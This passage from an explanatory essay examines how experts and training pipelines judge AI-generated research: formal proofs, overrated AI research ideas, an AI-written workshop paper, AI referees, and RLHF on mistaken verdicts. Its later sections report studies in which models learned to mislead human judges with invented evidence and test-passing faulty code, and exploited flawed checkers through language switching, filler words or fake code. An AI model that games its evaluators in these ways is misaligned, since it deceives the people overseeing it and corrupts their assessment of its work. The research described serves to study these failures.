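which is never negative when x is −1 or more. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof of this fact, which factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square cannot be negative and x + 1 is not negative for these values of x. ChatGPT used the correct one, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the formal proof was valid, but the written proof was still wrong.

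An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean keeps revising its code until Lean accepts that it proves the theorem, without any check that the code follows the original reasoning. If the written proof contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, Bastounis and colleagues describe two mismatches in detail. The first concerns a bound on the size of a function's first m derivatives. According to the paper, this bound requires m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker. The numbers differ because the two arguments sum different infinite series. The second mismatch concerns a bound on a term involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different method, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

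Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the code shows the theorem to be correct. The stronger estimate was evidently not needed, since the formal proof reached the theorem with the weaker one. The mismatch matters more to a mathematician who wants to use the estimate with m + 4 derivatives in other work. That estimate appears in a paper that seems to have passed a computer check, but the check covered the weaker one, so referees need to check the paper as much as any other.

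They also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because mathematical writing can contain ambiguities that no program could resolve. Someone can still compare a particular paper with its code. They did so themselves, and ChatGPT pointed to the same two discrepancies after about three minutes' work on each.

Torres notes that Alpöge's proof avoids the problem because it has no written version to differ from. If he publishes the exposition he has planned, mathematicians will have to check whether its readable argument proves the certified theorem.

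### Results that mathematicians did not expect

The Riemann proof is a poor test of how experts treat unprecedented claims, because only the kind of proof was new. The conclusion surprised nobody, and thousands of published papers already assume the hypothesis is true. Experts would have had much stronger prior beliefs against a disproof.

In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. On 26 June Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete formal proof of the counterexample that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. A specialist in formalisation, whose account appears on the link blog skybrian-links, recalls that this changed his idea of what was possible. As recently as 2025 he had thought that formalising global class field theory, a large body of number theory, was a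 fantasy. He had been wrong about what AI could do, but he had not rejected a correct theorem.

Once a formal proof exists, prior beliefs affect the verdict much less. Unlike Mahoney's referees, a proof checker's kernel applies the same rules whether or not a theorem is welcome, so a mathematician who still believed Erdős's conjecture would have to find a fault in the formal statement or the checkers. But this helps only when someone produces a formal proof and someone else checks it.

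Before that point, a claim can still fail because its first judge finds it implausible, and that judge may now be the AI system that produced it. Anthropic reports such a case from August 2026, when someone asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not succeed, but it found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which it at first doubted. It then offered to write the work up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague examined the argument, and Claude and another employee produced a formal version that passed Comparator. If Claude had dropped the result when it first doubted it, mathematicians would have had nothing to judge, just as nobody heard about the five-fold diffraction pattern that a student had kept to himself.

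### Is a proof that nobody understands a proof?

The most serious complaints about AI proofs apply even when the proofs are correct. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a valid formal proof may still fall short of what mathematicians mean by a proof. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes logical proofs, which are valid deductions that a machine can check, from intelligible proofs, which give people ideas that they can grasp, pass on and use to make further progress.

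For most of history, they write, validity and intelligibility came together, because nobody could construct a very complicated deduction without understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now separate the two. They think a real solution must have both, and as an example of why intelligibility alone is not enough, they mention a famous theorem by William Thurston whose proofs were so incomplete that other mathematicians complained of a roadblock. On this view, OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes is a "genuine and important contribution" that makes the result certain, but it is an answer to the problem and not yet a solution.

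After the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede added an argument about trust. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they write that proofs have a special status because they give reasons for belief that do not depend on anyone's word. In principle, a mathematician can check a proof alone, but nobody can check this one by reading its 17 million lines.

This last point is weaker than it looks because, as they concede, mathematicians already take results from outside their specialities on trust. Someone who reruns the checks on Alpöge's proof has to trust a computer and the people who wrote the checkers, but doesn't have to take Alpöge's word for anything. That is arguably less trust than most readers place in the author and referees of a long paper in a distant field. Their first argument is stronger, because a formal proof without an explanation lacks something that mathematicians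 have good reason to want, whether or not it should be called a proof.

Neither argument rejects a claim as false. De Toffoli and Duede do not say that the Riemann hypothesis is false or that the code fails. A historian who listed "empty triumph" beside Lord Kelvin's suspicion that X-rays were a hoax would be confusing a judgement of worth with one of truth, as popular accounts of the *Journal of Applied Physics* and quasicrystals do.

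Buzzard's comment on Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can be misread in the same way. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days, completing a task for which he held a five-year grant. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. But he had compiled the code himself, and he congratulated the company in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The code follows an exposition of the proof from 1995, so mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true and why.

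The value of an unexplained proof depends on what people wanted from the problem. In September, before OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, used Navier–Stokes as an example of what could be lost (Tao, 2026). He pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters already know from practice how far to trust the equations, so an answer either way would hardly affect them. Mathematicians mainly hoped that the search for a solution would produce methods they could use elsewhere. Tao feared that a largely AI-generated solution would spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

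The Riemann hypothesis is different because so many theorems depend on it. When the proof passed its checks, every published result whose only unproved assumption was the classical hypothesis became a theorem, whether or not anyone understood the proof. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider families of functions that mathematicians often include in that hypothesis. It is therefore wrong to call the proof "empty", even if its ideas take years to extract.

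Tao avoids the dispute over the word "proof" by treating understanding as a matter of degree. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he ranked three AI-assisted results announced together on 20 November by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable proof about the Euler equations for frictionless fluids. A new Navier–Stokes proof came second, with a clear strategy but a paper that still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof came last, though Tao thought it would help that mathematicians could ask a human author questions. This scale seems more useful than a definition, since a proof can move up it. Alpöge expects people to be able to simplify his argument massively.

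Some mathematicians object mainly to how companies have behaved. In June 2026 an interdisciplinary group issued the Leiden Declaration, which asks researchers who use AI to follow the principles of open science and to "affirm the humanity of authorship". De Toffoli and Duede write that many people think AI firms have ignored it by announcing breakthroughs before mathematicians could review them. Others worry about the quality of future work. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the new tools but warn that rushing to put all of mathematics into code would probably do lasting damage. Buzzard's example of the simple groups suggests that this could happen if later proofs depend on thousands of definitions that no person has read.

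De Toffoli and Duede also reject the common reassurance that mathematicians can carry on as chess players did after computers beat them. This comparison draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that the point of playing a game is not only to win. They think it concedes too much, because mathematicians also build theories, connect distant subjects and decide which questions are worth asking, and that work continues after a machine answers one of those questions.

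The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it may eventually have to decide how much understanding a proof must provide. It has written of the Navier–Stokes problem that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that the institute had not recognised Alpöge's proof by 25 November, but five days is much too short a time to treat its silence as a refusal.

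## How experts judge AI research that no program can check

Lean can check an AI system's proof, but people still have to judge claims that no program can check, such as whether an alloy is a quasicrystal or whether an idea deserves a year of someone's time. Their judgment seems to depend heavily on whether the work looks familiar. Experts overrated ordinary-looking AI research ideas that nobody had tried, and referees passed a conventional AI-written paper whose experiment had a serious flaw. In the clearest false rejection, a physicist at first disbelieved a strange experiment that his own software had designed.

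### Ideas that scored lower once someone tried them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from people with ideas from a large language model (LLM). Forty-nine specialists in language processing each proposed a new way of prompting such models, on a topic such as reducing bias or factual errors. An AI system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them to find the best. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the writing would not reveal whether a person or the AI had produced them.

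Seventy-nine specialists reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them. They gave the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a gap too large to attribute to chance. They rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Their overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and barely with feasibility (0.10).

The comparison favoured the AI system somewhat, because the human writers considered their proposals about average by their own standards, and most had thought of them on the spot. The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. When the team split them into two groups, the groups agreed on whether an idea was among the best or the worst only 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

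A prediction that a method will work is easier to prove wrong than a novelty score. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one a research idea to test. People had written 19 of the ideas and an AI system had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 specialists then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

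| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, which is good evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores than the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects that reversal could be chance, so it is weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

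Chance in which ideas the researchers drew probably caused some of the drop. The AI ideas they carried out had earlier scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with an average of about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the first study, and the human ideas had scored 4.8, compared with an average of 5.1. Scores that are unusually high or low by chance tend to move back towards the average on a second rating. Even if chance fully explained both differences, it would account for only about 0.8 of the 1.8 points by which the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell more than the human ideas' scores.

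The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. They hardly ever mentioned missing comparisons or high computing costs, which reviewers of the finished projects noticed at once. One AI proposal had impressed them by promising to recruit native speakers of several languages as judges. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM instead, and a reviewer marked this as a weakness. But Si and colleagues still found the same pattern after removing all six ideas with changes of this kind.

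These reviewers rewarded novelty, but the medical school's evaluators marked down the most novel grant proposals. The two results are compatible, because a new way of prompting a model is hardly an unprecedented claim. The AI system is more than two years old, so its ideas are a poor guide to what current models can propose. The finding about the reviewers is probably less dated, since reviewers still have to guess how an experiment will turn out.

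### The AI paper that passed review

The AI Scientist, a system developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, generates a research question, runs the experiments on a computer and writes the paper. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe submitting three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The referees knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, high enough for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

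People had chosen three of the system's roughly 40 ideas and the best manuscript from several attempts at each, but they had not edited the text or the code. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, according to Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the account of the project in *Nature*. If each of the three papers had the same chance as an average submission, the probability that at least one would pass was

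1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97

The result showed that an AI system could write a paper that referees found acceptable for a workshop, but it gave little evidence of whether the system could do important research. ICLR's main conference accepted 32 per cent of submissions, and the team judged none of the three papers good enough for it. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, the information scientist Jodi Schneider said that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into such a workshop.

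The paper tested a training method meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that it did not help. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found that about 57 per cent of the examples overlapped between the training set and the test set, and examples a network has already seen cannot show how it handles new ones. Neither published review mentions the overlap, though the referees may have been unable to see it.

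Other mistakes were visible in the paper itself. One of its figures contradicted its claim about which of two models did better. The paper described the training method so unclearly that a reader might think the method acted on the wrong part of the network, and one referee's summary contains that misunderstanding. The other referee recommended acceptance but chose a confidence level meaning they had quite likely missed central parts of the work.

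The referees accepted weak evidence, but the claim may still be true, since the training method could well be useless. The case also doesn't show that they were more lenient with an AI system than they would have been with a person. Most of Mahoney's referees who liked the results of a human-written paper also failed to report its impossible step.

### Does an AI label make experts reject good work?

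The most direct way to test for prejudice against AI research is to give experts identical work and tell only some of them that an AI system produced it. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) write in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* that nobody has yet run this test on human referees using the statements on AI use that conferences now require.

The most closely related studies of expert readers do not show a simple penalty for AI involvement. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts compared three versions of research abstracts, one written by people, one written by an LLM and one edited by an LLM. Among readers who knew which was which, 55 per cent preferred the edited version. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians could not tell AI advice from expert advice, but gave higher ratings to whatever they believed an expert had written. They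 may have been prejudiced against AI, or they may have guessed that an expert wrote the advice because they thought it was good.

Research on general readers has found little effect either. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blog posts in eleven countries, found that readers did not distrust text they knew was written by AI. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) put different author labels on the same very short stories and found no reliable difference in how 254 readers rated them. Both results are weak evidence about how a referee would decide whether a startling measurement is real.

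AI reviewers do give lower ratings to papers labelled as entirely the work of AI. Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to ICLR and changed only the statement of how the authors had used AI. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews. Compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI, a statement that AI had helped with writing, coding or research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings. A statement that AI had done all the work lowered every reviewer's ratings, by between 0.2 and 4.1 points on a ten-point scale.

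An intermediate statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. Three of the six AI reviewers rated papers with this statement significantly lower, by about 0.1 to 0.5 points. In a simulated conference that accepted the best 27 per cent of papers, penalties of this size led the reviewers to reject 8 to 18 percentage points more of the initially accepted papers than a second review alone would have.

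These penalties may be justified. If fully automated papers contain more errors, a reviewer without time to check the code can reasonably trust them less. Of the statements about AI use, only the one saying that AI had done everything lacked a sentence in which the authors took responsibility, and this omission may explain some of the penalty. Leysen and colleagues did not know which of the 150 papers were correct, so they could not count false rejections.

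### Strange designs from a computer

In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used an algorithm called Urania to improve on LIGO, the pair of American observatories that first detected gravitational waves. They started with a simulated grid of mirrors, lasers and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable settings, which Urania repeatedly changed to make the detector more sensitive. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found 50 designs that beat an optimised version of LIGO's planned successor. *Physical Review X* published the work in 2025.

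Rana Adhikari had led the team that optimised LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s, so few people were better qualified to judge the AI's designs. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, he says that if his students had brought him such a design, he would have told them "that's ridiculous". His team took months to understand one feature, an extra three-kilometre ring that circulates the light before detection. The ring probably relied on theoretical ideas that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment.

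Adhikari did not reject the design, because it performed well in the simulation. But nobody has built any of the 50 detectors, so the magazine's claim that "they work" overstates the evidence. Krenn and colleagues found that heat would cause unacceptable noise in some simplified designs, which they then had to optimise again. They also leave open how to control the detectors and how well the detectors would tolerate imperfections.

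Urania also produced designs that deserved rejection. When the simulation calculated sensitivity at too few frequencies, the algorithm found detectors that scored well only because they responded strongly at exactly those frequencies and nowhere else. A physicist who distrusted every strange design would have correctly rejected these, but might also have wrongly rejected the ring.

Mario Krenn himself at first wrongly rejected another design. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues proposed a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted, so that they share a single quantum state, by making a joint measurement on their partner photons. When Krenn's student Soren Arlt asked the group's software for the best way to do this, it returned a layout that looked nothing like Zeilinger's. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine.

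A separate mathematical analysis showed that the layout should work. In December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it and reported the result in *Entangling independent particles by path identity* (2024). They detected four photons and entangled two independent ones without the joint measurement. Krenn's disbelief did no lasting harm because he could check the layout with some algebra, but nobody has counted the strange designs that physicists discarded without checking.

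An earlier example comes from the game of Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators called AlphaGo's move 37 strange and wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professional players came to admire the move.

### What changes when the claimant is a machine

A scientist who makes a startling claim risks their reputation, so John Cahn's willingness to sign the quasicrystal paper showed how sure he was. An AI system has no reputation to lose, so the fact that it makes a claim is weaker evidence that the claim is true. Judges who trust its claims as much as a scientist's will accept more false ones. The problem is smaller when a person vouches for the work, as the authors did in most of the AI-use statements that Leysen and colleagues read.

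AI systems can also produce claims in large numbers. Scientific American reports that the AI Scientist needed about 15 hours and $140 to produce a paper. If referees wrongly accept one bad paper in 20, someone submitting bad papers at that price can expect one acceptance for every $2,800 spent. If referees keep the same standards, more submissions will therefore lead to more false acceptances. Editors who respond by refusing AI-written papers unread also turn away correct claims. ICLR's main conference already bars papers written purely by AI.

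A clear, well-organised argument used to take effort and some knowledge of the subject, so it was modest evidence that the author was competent. An AI model can write one as easily for a wrong claim as for a right one, so good prose is now almost no evidence that the claim is right, and judges who still reward it will accept too many wrong claims.

Human experts may partly resist this. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), a researcher and three AI models each wrote one-page plans for the same eight projects. Four experienced physicists, who weren't told who had written each plan, guessed the author and then scored the plan. They guessed right more than 70 per cent of the time, and gave the AI plans an average of 3.51 out of 5 and the human plans 3.52. They may have liked the AI plans' polish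 but marked them down for looking machine-made, so that the two biases cancelled out. Nobody carried out the plans, so there is no way to tell which scores were deserved.

The last difference is that judges cannot question an AI as they would a human claimant. Dan Shechtman could tell a doubter how he had looked for twinned crystals, but Urania could not explain why it had added a ring, so Adhikari's team had to work it out. Few referees will spend months on that when dismissing a strange result is much easier, so this favours false rejection. A chatbot does answer questions, but its answer may be a new argument rather than an account of how it reached the result. If the judge is easily satisfied, that favours false acceptance.

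### Do AI referees share the field's prior?

Conferences have begun to use AI referees as well. Leysen and colleagues report that the 2026 AAAI conference gave its senior committee members an AI-generated review of each of 22,977 papers. Language models learn largely from published text, and most published science has already passed peer review, so the models have very likely learned the field's prior beliefs along with its facts.

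Developers also test AI referees by how well they agree with past decisions. Lu and colleagues compared the judgments of the AI Scientist's reviewing program with ICLR's decisions. They also compared its errors with those of human committees at NeurIPS, another large conference, where two committees judged the same papers in 2021.

| | Papers the conference accepted that this judge rejected | Papers the conference rejected that this judge accepted |
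|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 52% | 17% |
| AI reviewer, ICLR 2025 papers | 17% | 52% |

The two judges agreed with the conferences equally often, if accepted and rejected papers count equally, but they differed from them in opposite directions, with the AI reviewer far more lenient. Nobody checked whether the conferences' decisions were right, and an AI referee that agreed perfectly with past committees would repeat all their false rejections.

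A referee can be lenient without being open to new ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites 2025 work which found that LLM reviews focused too much on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than expert reviews did. That could hurt a paper whose main strength is a new idea, but it could help a correct unprecedented claim with sound methods if the AI referee gives less attention to whether the conclusion is plausible.

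AI referees prefer a familiar style. In the physics test by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 scored the AI plans about 0.9 points higher than the human plans. For clarity and structure, they gave the AI plans almost full marks and the human plans 3.75. Both rated ChatGPT's plans highest, so neither seemed to favour its own maker's model. Every plan had the same underlying ideas, so the test could not show how AI reviewers treat novel ideas.

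Using several AI referees may not solve the problem. The six that Leysen and colleagues tested ranked the papers quite differently, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.66, yet all six gave papers lower scores when AI had done all the work. Averaging their scores would reduce the effect of the disagreements but keep the shared penalty.

None of these studies gave an AI referee a correct claim that contradicted the accepted view in its field. Researchers could try this by training a model only on papers from before 1982 and having it review Shechtman's results. They could not use current models, which were all trained on text stating that quasicrystals exist.

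## What training on mistaken expert verdicts teaches a model

When a journal rejects a correct paper, the author can send it to another journal, but training a model on the same mistaken verdict makes the model less likely to give that kind of answer to anyone. Training on a false acceptance makes the error more common.

### From a verdict to a reward signal

The usual way to train a model on people's verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

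1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. Experts mark each answer as right or wrong, or say which of two answers is better.
3. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what the experts would say about answers they have not read.
4. The first model answers many more questions, and the reward model scores the answers. A training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.

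Developers need the reward model because people cannot read every response. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, writes in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, took about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 episodes.

A reward model trained on expert verdicts learns the experts' mistakes and adds its own. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time calls it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. A score also doesn't record why an expert withheld approval, so rejecting a claim as unproven has the same effect on training as rejecting it as false.

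### A worked example

Suppose experts approve 95 per cent of familiar correct answers, 60 per cent of convincing wrong answers and 50 per cent of unprecedented correct answers, and the reward model learns these rates exactly. If a question has a familiar correct answer, that answer scores highest, so training favours it. If the correct answer is unprecedented, it scores 0.50 while a convincing wrong answer scores 0.60, so training favours the wrong answer.

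The difference is small but it compounds. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of the error by e raised to the difference in scores:

odds of the error after n rounds = odds at the start × e^(0.1n)

If the model at first gives the two answers equally often, training has this effect:

| Rounds of training | Convincing error | Unprecedented correct answer | Average approval |
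|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 57% |
| 30 | 95% | 5% | 59.5% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 59.9% |

Developers who looked only at approval would think the model was improving.

Adding experts with the same prior would still leave the error ranked above the correct answer, because it only measures the same averages more precisely. If nine such experts voted independently, the gap would widen, with a majority approving the error 73 per cent of the time and the correct answer 50 per cent. If their verdicts always coincided, the figures would stay at 60 and 50 per cent. AI judges have a similar problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

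Gupta and Joshi also describe a rule for checkers that make random mistakes. It subtracts the percentage of wrong answers that the checker accepts from the percentage of correct answers that it accepts. If the result is positive, the model learns. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, performance collapses. For the questions with unprecedented answers, the result is 50 − 60 = −10 points. But if nine out of ten correct answers are familiar, experts approve 90.5 per cent of correct answers overall, and the result is 30.5 points. The average over all questions can therefore be positive even when training makes the model worse on questions with unprecedented answers.

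These approval rates are invented. If experts approved unprecedented correct answers 65 per cent of the time, training would favour the correct answers. But experts can overrate plausible, untested work, as specialists did when they reviewed AI research ideas.

### Why the two errors behave differently

Suppose that one in 100 of a model's answers contains an error that always fools the experts. Among 300 answers, the chance of at least one such error is

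1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

and once one appears, training makes it more common. A correct answer that experts always reject never earns a reward, however many times the model produces it. Producing more answers therefore helps training find whatever fools the judge, but does nothing for a correct answer that the judge refuses to accept.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested both errors by training small language models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese, and another, OLMo, learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both still learned arithmetic, but more slowly.

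Another checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The trained model wrote pretend computer code with an arbitrary number at the end, rather than just adding the word to good answers. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with an accurate checker. When the word was "Certainly", which can easily precede correct arithmetic, accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent.

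The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed the models. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it wrongly accepted fewer answers at first. This is probably because it pushed the models to aim consistently too high or too low.

Qwen could avoid false rejection by changing language because the checker rejected answers for their form. An expert who rejects an unprecedented claim objects to its content, so a model can usually avoid rejection only by dropping the claim. It might also learn to make the claim sound ordinary, much as John Cahn suspected Dan Shechtman of hiding his discovery in a routine paper, but Egashira and colleagues did not test this. They point out that a model can learn nothing in a domain where the checker rejects every answer.

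Random mistakes do much less harm than mistakes that follow a pattern, which a model can learn. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40 per cent of mathematics questions still reached 72 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent when every reward was right. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that models exploited a checker's false acceptances more when the same flaw affected more of the questions. An expert preference for familiar-sounding answers would affect nearly every question. These experiments used computer checkers, though, and human experts may notice a trick that a program would accept indefinitely.

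### Training that raised approval but not correctness

In 2024 Wen and colleagues reported that models they had trained to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs misled human judges. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. After training, the judges approved the models' work more often, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct.

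| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and supported them with more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote.

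In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in the training: the reward model for the story questions never saw the stories, and the model being trained saw extracts too short for it to work out the answer in about 87 per cent of cases, so it could earn more reward only by sounding persuasive. When the researchers supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

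They repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. When they put the original faults back, the newer model barely improved at the task but did not get worse, so the change of model also explains part of the difference. They accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people.

The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary training has this effect. They are more informative about judges who cannot see the evidence. An expert who rates an untested claim by how plausible it sounds is in roughly the same position. The repaired experiment suggests that correct answers are easier to reward when judges can see the evidence.

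### When the model knows more than its supervisor

A capable model might recognise some of its supervisor's mistakes and not copy them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by training GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − supervisor)

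If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75, and a student trained on true labels 90, the first student has recovered half the gap between 60 and 90. That share was typical on language tasks. It rose to nearly 80 per cent when the researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. But students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what the reward model does in RLHF.

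The pattern of the supervisor's errors made a large difference. When Burns and colleagues replaced those errors with the same number of random ones, the student largely averaged them out. When they wrote the supervisor's label into every question, which made it trivial to copy, the share of the performance gap that the student recovered fell to about zero.

A prejudice against unprecedented claims is probably easy to copy, since a model that has read a field's textbooks can tell which claims contradict them. Burns and colleagues also warn that future models may imitate people better than their student models imitated weak models. They add that the student models had learned from text written by people who could already do the tasks. This second warning matters even more for unprecedented claims, because no such text exists for a discovery that nobody has made.

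Later work has narrowed the gap between students trained on a weaker supervisor's labels and models trained on true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that the supervisor's quality limits the student's, and that too much training makes the student fit the supervisor's errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that the gap usually remains, and proposes learning which labels to trust.

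The largest gain came from AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), report that two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap on a test of chat preferences. Nine Claude agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000. But one of the agents' best methods produced no clear improvement when the team tried it on a production model.

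The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score based on the true labels. The methods they found train a student without true labels, but the agents needed those labels to learn which methods worked. Nobody has true labels for a claim that experts cannot yet judge. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that designing good evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck.

### Is judging easier than producing?

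Many AI researchers expect people to be able to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, because judging work is often easier than producing it. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. In his 2022 essay, Leike argues that if judging is also easier than producing in research, people with AI assistants can judge work they could not have done and use those judgements to train systems on harder and harder tasks.

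Leike's evidence includes peer review. A paper for the NeurIPS conference takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet two committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions. He later made the same claim about academic research generally in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

The 77 per cent agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on about 63 per cent of papers. Committees with the same prior beliefs can also agree on a mistake.

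Judging an answer is easier than proposing it only if there is a check that takes little work and the judge relies on that check instead of on how plausible the answer seems. Checking a sudoku solution meets both conditions. The decisive checks for continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers were surveys of the ocean floor and long clinical trials, so judging these claims properly took more work than proposing them.

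Other experts had good evidence and were still wrong. Linus Pauling ignored a published diffraction pattern that his theory of twinned crystals could not explain, and Charles Schuchert dismissed the similarities he had counted between Africa and South America.

Researchers in both fields, however, changed their minds when better evidence came. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that whole scientific fields have rejected well-supported ideas, but that repeated testing has often corrected such errors. This supports a narrower version of Leike's argument, in which judging a claim becomes easier than producing one once someone has found a test that separates it from its rivals.

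Training a model on a mistaken verdict can prevent the mistake from being corrected. Barry Marshall kept studying his bacterium after a conference rejected his report, but the model in the worked example almost stops giving the correct answer, so nobody is likely to test it. Kevin Zollman's imaginary doctors get stuck in the same way when they all stop prescribing the better drug. Developers could avoid this by keeping rejected answers and reassessing them when new evidence appears.

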